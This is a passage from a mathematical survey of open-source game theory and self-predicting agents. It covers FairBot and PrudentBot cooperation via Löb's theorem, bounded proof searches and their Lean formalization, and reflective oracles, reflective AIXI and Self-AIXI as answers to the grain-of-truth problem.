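FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too, and what Peano Arithmetic proves about programs is true.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although there is a plausible argument that they must defect. Each cooperates only if it has proved that the other will. A proof that they cooperate therefore seems to require showing that the first finds a proof that the second finds a proof, and so on for ever, which no finite proof could do. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs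 would do, and that all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid reason for the right one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe later audiences of about 100 computer science students and faculty. After five minutes' discussion, about 95 per cent expected the programs to defect.

The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found the first proof, and Barasz and colleagues give a version that works even if the two programs have different texts. Let $A$ be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let $B$ be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

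1. Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. These formulas restate the code: each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. It therefore proves $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$.
3. It also proves $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$, because a proof of both sentences can easily be turned into a proof of each.
4. From lines 2 and 3 it proves $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
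5. By Löb's theorem, it proves $A \land B$.

So there is a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

There is no regress, because the proof doesn't follow the programs step by step. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate", and the only fact it needs about the FairBots is that they act on proofs. Whether a proof exists doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it yet, so the FairBots aren't stuck like two people at a door, each waiting for the other to move, as the verbal argument implies.

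Mutual defection is not as consistent as mutual cooperation for two FairBots, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and ignores proofs of defection. The obedient agent did whatever a forecast named, so both forecasts were accurate. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", never exploits an opponent, since it defects only when it has proved that the opponent will. But replacing "cooperates" with "defects" throughout the five lines above gives a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other. Critch and colleagues note that many readers expect them to cooperate, because CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

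Two FairBots cooperate despite differences that would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating. They can be written in different languages and can even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms extend a common theory that can carry out the argument. For example, they would still cooperate if one assumed that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other assumed that it is inconsistent.

A player whose opponent has handed in FairBot can't get more than 2, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. A player could not gain by changing FairBot to defect after it finds its proof, even if the other program's move no longer depends on what it does at that point. The changed program would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have read the added step.

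Programs can also get this result without proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that compare texts, search for proofs or simulate each other can all cooperate in equilibrium. The simulating programs avoid an endless loop by cooperating without a simulation in a small, random fraction of cases. According to Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), defenders of simulation consider it more robust and "less mind-bending" than using Löb's theorem.

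### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that decency doesn't require this. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, and nobody thinks she owes it to the virus to go out and infect her friends.

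Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with a program $X$ if two conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that $X$ cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano Arithmetic together with the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent proves that $X$ defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes programs that would cooperate with anyone. It needs the extra axiom because of programs like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can prove that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. Showing that FairBot finds no such proof therefore requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

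PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and can't be exploited. Barasz and colleagues prove that the test against a third program is necessary. Suppose a program decides only by what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. Peano Arithmetic then proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The program has no other information about either opponent, so it must cooperate with both.

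### Computing the result of a match

If there is no proof to find, an unlimited search never ends, so nobody could run FairBot as described. Provability logic still gives a mechanical way to compute what FairBot and PrudentBot would do. It treats $\Box$ as a logical symbol with its own rules, including Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if a formula of this logic determines its move and every reference to the opponent's behaviour in that formula is inside a $\Box$. For FairBot and PrudentBot the formulas are

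$$[FB(X)=C] \leftrightarrow \Box[X(FB)=C],$$

$$[PB(X)=C] \leftrightarrow \Box[X(PB)=C]\;\land\;\Box\bigl(\neg\Box\bot \to [X(DB)=D]\bigr).$$

Here $FB(X)$ is FairBot's move against $X$, $DB$ is DefectBot, $C$ and $D$ mean cooperate and defect, and $\neg\Box\bot$ means that Peano Arithmetic proves no contradiction. When two modal agents meet, each agent's formula refers to the other's move. Such circular definitions could have no solution or several, as when a forecast depends on the reaction to it. In provability logic there is exactly one solution, because a formula has a unique fixed point whenever every self-reference is inside a $\Box$.

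The solution can be worked out in stages, numbered from 0. At each stage, $\Box S$ counts as true if $S$ was true at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so $\Box S$ is true there for every $S$, as if Peano Arithmetic proved everything. The moves stop changing after finitely many stages, and each program actually makes the move it settles on.

| Match (move of the first program) | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
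|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

The table also shows which statements each theory proves. Peano Arithmetic proves those that are true at every stage. With the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, a statement only has to be true from stage 1 onwards. FairBot's defection against DefectBot begins at stage 1, so proving it requires the extra axiom. If PrudentBot's second condition used Peano Arithmetic alone, PrudentBot would fail its own test because it cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other from stage 1 onwards.

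Two of the authors wrote a computer program that checks these results. Critch and colleagues report that it can run tournaments among dozens of modal agents. No modal agent is best, because for any two that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### When the search has to stop

A program that anyone could run has to stop searching for proofs at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit. It checks every possible proof of up to $k$ characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate. The limit can change the result. CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, cooperates with DefectBot if its limit is 10 characters, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

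The five-line argument shows that a proof of cooperation exists, but this is not enough for two DupocBots, because if the shortest such proof is longer than $k$, neither program finds it and both defect. Löb's theorem gives no bound on the proof's length, and the step from "there is a proof" to "there is a proof that there is a proof" can make a proof much longer.

Critch's bounded version of the theorem deals with this. Write $\Box_n S$ for "$S$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. Then, for a suitable function $f$,

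$$\text{if}\;\vdash \forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\bigr),\quad\text{then for some } \hat{k},\;\vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k),$$

where $\vdash$ means that the proof system proves what follows. The theorem has conditions that the original doesn't need:

- The system can describe every computable function.
- It can write the number $k$ in about $\log k$ symbols, as binary notation does.
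- It allows abbreviations, so that a long expression doesn't have to appear in full each time.
- The function $f$ is computable and grows fast enough. If $\mathcal{E}(n)$ bounds the length of the proof that an $n$-character proof exists, then $f(k)$ must outgrow $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$.

The logarithm appears because a single proof covers all values of $k$, and proving the result for a particular value takes only a few more lines containing that number. A trillion takes 40 binary digits to write, so raising the limit to a trillion adds far more room for the proof than the longer number uses up.

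For two DupocBots, let $p(k)$ be the statement "DupocBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy", and let $f(k) = k$. If a proof of $p(k)$ fits within the limit, the program finds it and cooperates, so the premise of the theorem holds. The theorem then implies that two DupocBots cooperate for every large enough $k$. Critch extends the result to programs with different texts and different limits, provided that each program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates.

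No one knows how large $k$ has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks for explicit bounds in a particular proof system. The search is also slow, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search in any order. If the proof of cooperation were the first string that both programs tried, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. That works well for programs whose designers expected them to meet, but it doesn't help a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent.

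### DupocBot against CupodBot

With unlimited searches, the method of stages shows that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other. DupocBot cooperates at stage 0 and defects at every later stage, while CupodBot does the reverse. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is the same when both searches have a limit of $k$, but they couldn't prove it.

Critch and colleagues saw a gap in the natural argument about how DupocBot and CupodBot play each other. The argument is that their moves must be opposite because the programs are mirror images, and that DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because its opponent would then have exploited it. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's without changing the proof checker they both use, so a statement might have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one.

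Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by specifying a proof system that is itself symmetric. Earlier work had only listed what the system must be able to do. Their system, $S$, is Peano Arithmetic with two new constants, $c_C$ for cooperating and $c_D$ for defecting, and one new axiom. The axiom makes one constant 0 and the other 1, without specifying which is which. They write it in both orders, so that exchanging the constants turns each version into the other, and they measure proof length by counting symbols. The proof that settles the match then has four steps.

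1. Take any proof in $S$ and exchange $c_C$ and $c_D$ everywhere. The result is again a proof, and it has the same length.
2. A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the mirror-image program's search succeeds. If both programs in a match change into their mirror images, both moves are reversed.
3. Changing both programs in the match between DupocBot and CupodBot gives the same match with the seats exchanged. CupodBot's move must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's.
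4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every $k$.

A sentence in $S$ refers to a program by a code number, and an ordinary numeral for that number would not change when the constants are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the constants, so that exchanging them turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot. Their result is for $S$. The first step would fail in a system with an axiom that fixed $c_C$ as 0, although the match might still end in the same way.

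Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Their formalization is the first to cover programs with limited searches. Language models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines, but a reader has to trust only ten definitions, an existing library of formalized logic and Lean itself. About 96,000 of the lines prove a weaker form of an assumption made by Critch and colleagues. Critch and colleagues assumed that if a statement has a proof of $n$ symbols, the system can verify this with a proof whose length is proportional to $n$. For $S$, Duclaux and colleagues prove a bound that grows like $n^{16}$. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with $k$.

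They also found a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which describes a program, DIMCID, that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large enough $k$, DIMCID defects against everyone, although the paper gives it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement it looks for and make it defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it does defect. The rule, which sounds like a sensible precaution, lets the program act on a misleading proof about its own action.

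### Proving that a search fails

The formalization covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs and settles 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a limited search finds nothing.

In one of the nine cases, DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. That proof can have at most $k$ symbols, yet it must show that a search through all proofs of at most $k$ symbols fails to prove that DupocBot is CupodBot.

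Such a proof doesn't always exist. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So AntiBot does defect against itself, but no proof within the limit shows this. Like the agent that defied its forecast, AntiBot would do the opposite of any prediction it found, but here the only result is that it finds none.

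The difficulty with CupodTrollBot concerns the consistency of $S$. Let $\mathrm{Con}_S(n)$ be the statement that no proof of at most $n$ symbols in $S$ ends in a contradiction. $S$ can prove this for each particular $n$, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols for some positive $\varepsilon$, but nobody knows whether about $n$ symbols are enough. If DupocBot found its proof against CupodTrollBot, the two programs would cooperate, and about $n$ symbols would be enough for $n$ close to $k$. If DupocBot doesn't find the proof, it defects against a program that cooperates with it.

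The same question arises for PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with a limited search exists, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one that makes both of its tests in $S$ with limit $k$. The second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot and DupocBot both defect against DefectBot only because a search fails, so whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself or with DupocBot again depends on the length of the proofs that such searches fail.

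The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using an extra axiom for its second test. Duclaux and colleagues' version can't do this because their programs all search in $S$. A limited PrudentBot outside their framework could run the second test in $S$ together with the axiom that $S$ is consistent, which $S$ itself cannot prove. A proof of $\mathrm{Con}_S(n)$ would then take only a few lines for any $n$, and two such PrudentBots should cooperate once $k$ is large enough.

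## The view that an agent can include itself among its hypotheses

FairBot can reason only about programs whose source code it has. Most agents have to learn how others behave by watching them, and an agent might learn about itself the same way. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict its observations well. If the list includes a correct account of the agent's own behaviour, the agent can learn to predict itself as it predicts anything else. Such a list is hard to write because the agent's behaviour depends on everything in it.

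### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian agent's overall forecast $\xi$ is an average of its hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities $w$. For any hypothesis $\mu$ and any sequence of observations $x$,

$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x),$$

because the right-hand side is one term of the average and no other term is negative. Suppose $\mu$ has a prior probability of one in a thousand. Then $\mu$ can never give the observations more than a thousand times the probability that the agent gave them, however long the sequence becomes. An agent whose forecasts stayed worse than those of $\mu$ would eventually break this limit. So if $\mu$ is the true process, the agent's forecasts converge to the correct ones. If the true process isn't on the list, nothing guarantees this.

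The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the term "grain of truth" in 1993 for the condition that the true process has positive prior probability. They studied players who repeat the same game forever. If each player's beliefs about the others' strategies contain a grain of truth, and each acts optimally given its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

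The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small case where it holds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, strategy $\pi_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who is sure that its opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems about to defect, and then defect first. That plan is itself one of the strategies $\pi_t$, so two such players each have the other's actual strategy among their hypotheses. The condition fails if the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, because the best plan against the longer list is not on it.

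Adding the missing plan doesn't end the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Once player 2 considers the new plan possible, its own best plan changes, and player 1 has to add that one, which changes player 1's best plan again. The traffic office had the same trouble when it kept correcting its published forecast. The players need a fixed point, a list that already contains the best plans of players who use that list. A list of all possible strategies would contain them, but no prior can give every strategy a positive probability because there are uncountably many.

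AIXI has this problem in an extreme form, because its actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers. More powerful hypotheses don't help by themselves. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that if the hypotheses may consult any oracle (in computability theory, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer) with definite answers, the best predictor for the enlarged list is again too hard to compute to be on it.

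### One prior for actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs. An obvious fix is to let the hypotheses generate the actions as well as the percepts (observations together with their rewards). Each hypothesis then describes a whole history, which can include a hammer that changes the agent's later actions. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call Joint AIXI. It has a single universal prior over sequences of alternating actions and percepts, and it chooses the best actions according to that prior.

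Joint AIXI's actions are still harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis on its list describes the true history. Since it is hard to guarantee anything useful about such actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They test the prior on about the simplest environment there is. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, it observes nothing, and its reward is a copy of its action:

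$$e_t = a_t.$$

Ordinary AIXI learns the copying rule because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. Whatever the actions are, that hypothesis gives probability 1 to every correct reward, so its weight never falls below its starting value. Joint AIXI, however, has a prior with which it never fully learns the rule on at least one sequence of actions. On that sequence, the probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero.

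This can happen because a hypothesis about whole histories has to predict the actions as well as the rule that rewards copy them. One such hypothesis is that the actions are coin flips and the rewards copy them, but this gives every action a probability of only one half. The Bayesian guarantee limits how much worse the prior can predict than this hypothesis over actions and rewards combined. The prior can therefore predict the actions better than the hypothesis does and keep making mistakes about the rewards. The proof, which comes from earlier work by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose each action. No program could produce the resulting sequence.

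Normalising the prior removes the failure. Some of the programs behind the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so 0.5 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1 become 0.625 and 0.375. The normalised prior learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 as the history grows. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

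They also point out that their negative theorem is limited, because a working Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and may never produce the bad sequence. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. The theorem rules out one general proof that it would, but doesn't show that it fails.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Another repair gives the agent and its hypotheses the same additional power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, two deterministic players who are trying to win can't both predict each other. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt would let a player predict an ordinary program, but not an opponent that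 consults the same oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can flip coins and consult that very oracle. A question consists of a machine $M$ and a number $p$, and means roughly "Does $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(M = 1) > p &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers yes},\\
P(M = 1) < p &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers no},\\
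P(M = 1) = p &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle may answer either way, at random}.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a machine $M$ is designed to contradict the oracle. By the recursion theorem, $M$ can obtain its own code. It queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability that $M$ outputs 1.

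1. If $q > \tfrac12$, the oracle always answers yes. Then $M$ always outputs 0, so $q = 0$, which is a contradiction.
2. If $q < \tfrac12$, the oracle always answers no. Then $M$ always outputs 1, so $q = 1$, which is also a contradiction.
3. If $q = \tfrac12$, the oracle may answer at random. Since $M$ outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no, the oracle must answer no half the time.

The only consistent solution is that $M$ outputs 1 with probability ½ and the oracle's answer is a fair coin flip. If $M$ asked about 0.3 instead, the same reasoning would give $q = 0.3$, and the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7. The agent $D$ defeated every forecaster that gave a definite answer, but this oracle is right about $M$'s probabilities even though $M$ does the opposite of each answer it receives.

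$M$ might try to find its exact probability and then do something else. By asking about one number after another, it can narrow the probability down to any desired accuracy. But it can't establish that the probability is exactly 0.5, because at 0.5 the answers may be random, and $M$ can't distinguish a random yes from any other yes.

Some machines can run for ever without producing an output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs for ever with probability 0.2. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so it must answer as if the probability of a 1 were some number from 0.3 to 0.5. The definition doesn't fix which number. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires the oracle to use a single number for all questions about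 the same machine and input, and extends the definition to machines with more than two outputs. Every machine then yields a proper probability distribution, even if it sometimes fails to halt.

### Why such an oracle exists

The rules constrain infinitely many answers at once, and it isn't obvious that any oracle satisfies them all. The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues looks for a fixed point. Imagine two infinite tables, one with the probability of a yes to every question and the other with the probability that each machine outputs 1. One can revise both tables as follows:

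- If a machine's next step is a coin flip, its new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for the two states it might enter.
- If its next step is a question to the oracle, the average uses the listed probability of a yes.
- The new probability of a yes is 1 if the machine's listed probability is above $p$, 0 if it is below $p$, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if this revision can leave the pair unchanged. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that permit a set of results instead of a single one, guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted results is also permitted. The last rule meets this condition because it allows every number from 0 to 1. If the oracle had to give a definite answer when the probabilities were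 equal, only 0 and 1 would be permitted. The theorem wouldn't apply to a rule with that jump, and a similar jump made the election forecast fail.

The proof does not show how to find the oracle. Leike and colleagues give a method, which is a search that never ends. They number all the questions. At stage $k$ the search considers possible answers to the first $k$ questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each machine mentioned in those questions for $k$ steps and rejects any set of answers that conflicts with the outputs so far. Then it tries to extend a surviving set to stage $k+1$ and backtracks if no extension survives.

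A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers survive every stage, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search can change its choice at that stage only finitely often. Every answer therefore settles eventually, so some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A reflective oracle can't be used to determine which programs halt, even though it answers questions about what programs output. Its answers can be random, which removes the information needed to do so.

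### An AIXI on its own list

Leike and colleagues take as their hypotheses all environments that some machine with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute, once the oracle has filled in any missing probability. They prove that the Bayesian average over these hypotheses is itself one of them, and that a machine with the same oracle can compute the best action.

Choosing the best action is less simple than it sounds. A machine can estimate the values of two actions as accurately as it likes, but if the values are exactly equal, it can go on refining its estimates for ever without finding a winner. The solution is to build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

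$$\frac{V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) + 1}{2},$$

where $V$ is an action's expected value on a scale from 0 to 1, and ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

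The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is the same kind of machine as its hypotheses. Those hypotheses also include any computable world that contains several reflective AIXIs, so each has a grain of truth about the others. This solves the problem that Hutter's original agent could not.

When such agents know the game they are playing and know one another's programs, they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each shows heads half the time, with the randomness coming from the oracle. Classical game theory has to describe players and their mixed strategies as special objects, whereas here a player is part of the environment. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a converse, that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right will keep left under one oracle and right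 under another. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they reach, just as whoever picked the forecast for the obedient agent also picked its action.

The drivers avoid each other only if they consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate players. They suggest it might roughly fit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent predicting itself.

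### Two impossibility results

Several theorems had suggested that no large list could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, a list can't have four attractive properties at once. One is that every randomised strategy on the list has a deterministic counterpart, also on the list, which always picks an action that the randomised strategy had a fair chance of picking. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that the reflective list lacks this property. They number all the machines and consider a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what machine $t$ is likely to do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list has some number $t$ and is certain to differ from this strategy in round $t$, so none of them can be its counterpart.

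Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. After a tiny random amount is added to each payoff in Matching Pennies, a player will almost never find heads and tails exactly equal in value. A rational player randomises only when they are equal, so neither player randomises, and then either they fail to predict each other or one of them passes up a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective list is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the players' beliefs include many machines that sometimes fail to halt, and that the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. This can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

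The second part of the reply shows how much depends on the oracle. The players are indifferent because a fixed point requires it, not because of anything they have observed about pennies.

### When correct hypotheses are not enough

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use the reflective list, know the game and see one another's moves come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. This extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to a list that includes every computable strategy. Leike and colleagues had stated this extension earlier, but without a full proof.

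A grain of truth doesn't always help players who don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two reflective agents play Matching Pennies without knowing that they are playing a game or that anyone else is involved. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but its prior gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from "always heads" leads to a reward of zero forever. Player 1 has a similar belief about departing from its own pattern. Neither player takes the risk, so neither ever sees evidence against its belief.

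Each player's list of hypotheses contains the truth, and each player learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. A well-known remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try actions it would reject if it weighed all its hypotheses together. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. The drawback is that an agent using Thompson sampling will sometimes take a risk that turns out to be as bad as it expected.

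### A separate model of one's own behaviour

Reflective AIXI is on its own list, but when it plans, it still assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent in 2023, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions instead. It has two mixtures of hypotheses, $\xi$ for environments and $\zeta$ for its own policy, where a policy is a rule that turns histories into actions. After a history $h$ it chooses

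$$a \in \arg\max_{a}\; V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h\,a),$$

where $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h\,a)$ is the reward it expects if it does $a$ now and acts from then on as $\zeta$ predicts. The chain of $\max$ operators in AIXI's formula has shrunk to one, and a self-model has replaced the rest. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the way people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. They also relate it to learning programs that plan by an expensive search, train a model on the results, and use the model to narrow the next search. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, in which the model replaces the search.

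Professor Procrastinate shows what difference this makes. Let a finished review be worth 10 to him, a review that he accepts but doesn't write −5, and a refusal 0. AIXI in his place would accept, because it assumes that it will write the review next week. If $\zeta$ gives writing a probability of only 20 per cent, Self-AIXI values acceptance at

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -2,$$

and refuses. An agent that has to leave its own future choices out of its beliefs can't make this calculation for a plan that it is still choosing.

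But the self-model may be wrong. If Self-AIXI did not refuse, it would write when next week came, because it would again pick the action with the highest value, and writing is worth 10 and not writing −5. Because it refuses, it never finds this out. A proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI has to rule out such cases. Catt and colleagues did so by assuming, roughly, that the agent's forecasts about itself are not much worse after an unusual action than after its usual ones. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody had shown it to hold for any lists of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for mixtures based on a universal prior. They avoid the need for it by using agents that plan further ahead as time passes.

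The original proposal also assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies, but it did not give a list for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues provided one using a reflective oracle. The true policy and the true environment can then both be among the hypotheses, although the condition about unusual actions remains a separate problem.

### Learning half of a rule

Joint AIXI's prior could miss the copying rule because a hypothesis about the rewards had to come with a hypothesis about the actions. Kusum proved in August 2026 that a predictor with a reflective oracle doesn't have this weakness. Write the history as a sequence of bits in which the odd bits are actions and each even bit repeats the one before it. The argument compares the reflective predictor $\xi^O$ with a hypothesis $\nu$ that borrows from it:

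- At even positions, $\nu$ gives probability 1 to a repeat of the last bit.
- At odd positions, $\nu$ gives the same forecast as $\xi^O$.

A machine with the oracle can compute the forecasts of $\xi^O$, so it can also compute $\nu$, and $\nu$ is on the list. The predictor therefore can't fall behind $\nu$ by more than a fixed amount. The two agree at every odd position, so those positions cancel out, which leaves

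$$\sum_{n} -\log_2 \xi^O(\text{bit } 2n \mid \text{earlier bits}) \;\le\; B,$$

where $B$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule plus a constant. An infinite sum of non-negative terms can stay below a fixed bound only if the terms approach zero, so the probability of the correct even bit approaches 1. If $B$ is 50, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 50 times, because each of these cases adds at least 1 to the sum. It makes no difference who chooses the odd bits or how.

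The same proof doesn't work for the ordinary universal predictor, because its forecasts are too hard to compute for any hypothesis on its list to use them. The normalised version does learn rules that fix certain bits exactly, as it did in the copying environment. Kusum's result also covers rules that give only a probability, or a range of probabilities, for certain bits. Suppose the rule is that after a 1, the next bit is a 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. For any process that follows the rule, the reflective predictor's forecasts after a 1 approach that range with probability 1. Rules of this kind are simple cases of what Vanessa Kosoy calls incomplete models.

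Kusum also shows that the reflective predictor's forecasts are unbiased on every sequence, including those that no hypothesis on the list describes. A program can select the forecasts in some range by giving them weights that fall smoothly to zero at the range's edges. Whenever the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between forecast and outcome approaches zero.

This property constrains the forecasts for a sequence that always defies the predictor, with a 1 whenever the forecast for a 1 is below ½ and a 0 otherwise. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.48, the outcome would be a 1 each of those times, and the average error on them would stay above one half, which the property rules out. So only finitely many forecasts can be that low, and by the same reasoning only finitely many can be above 0.52. The same is true for any margin, so although a defiant agent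 can make every definite guess wrong, the forecasts must approach ½.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI's prior treats its policy and the environment as independent, so its own actions give it no evidence about other agents. The framework of Meulemans and colleagues drops this assumption. Like Joint AIXI, it uses one prior over complete histories, but its list of universes has a grain of truth.

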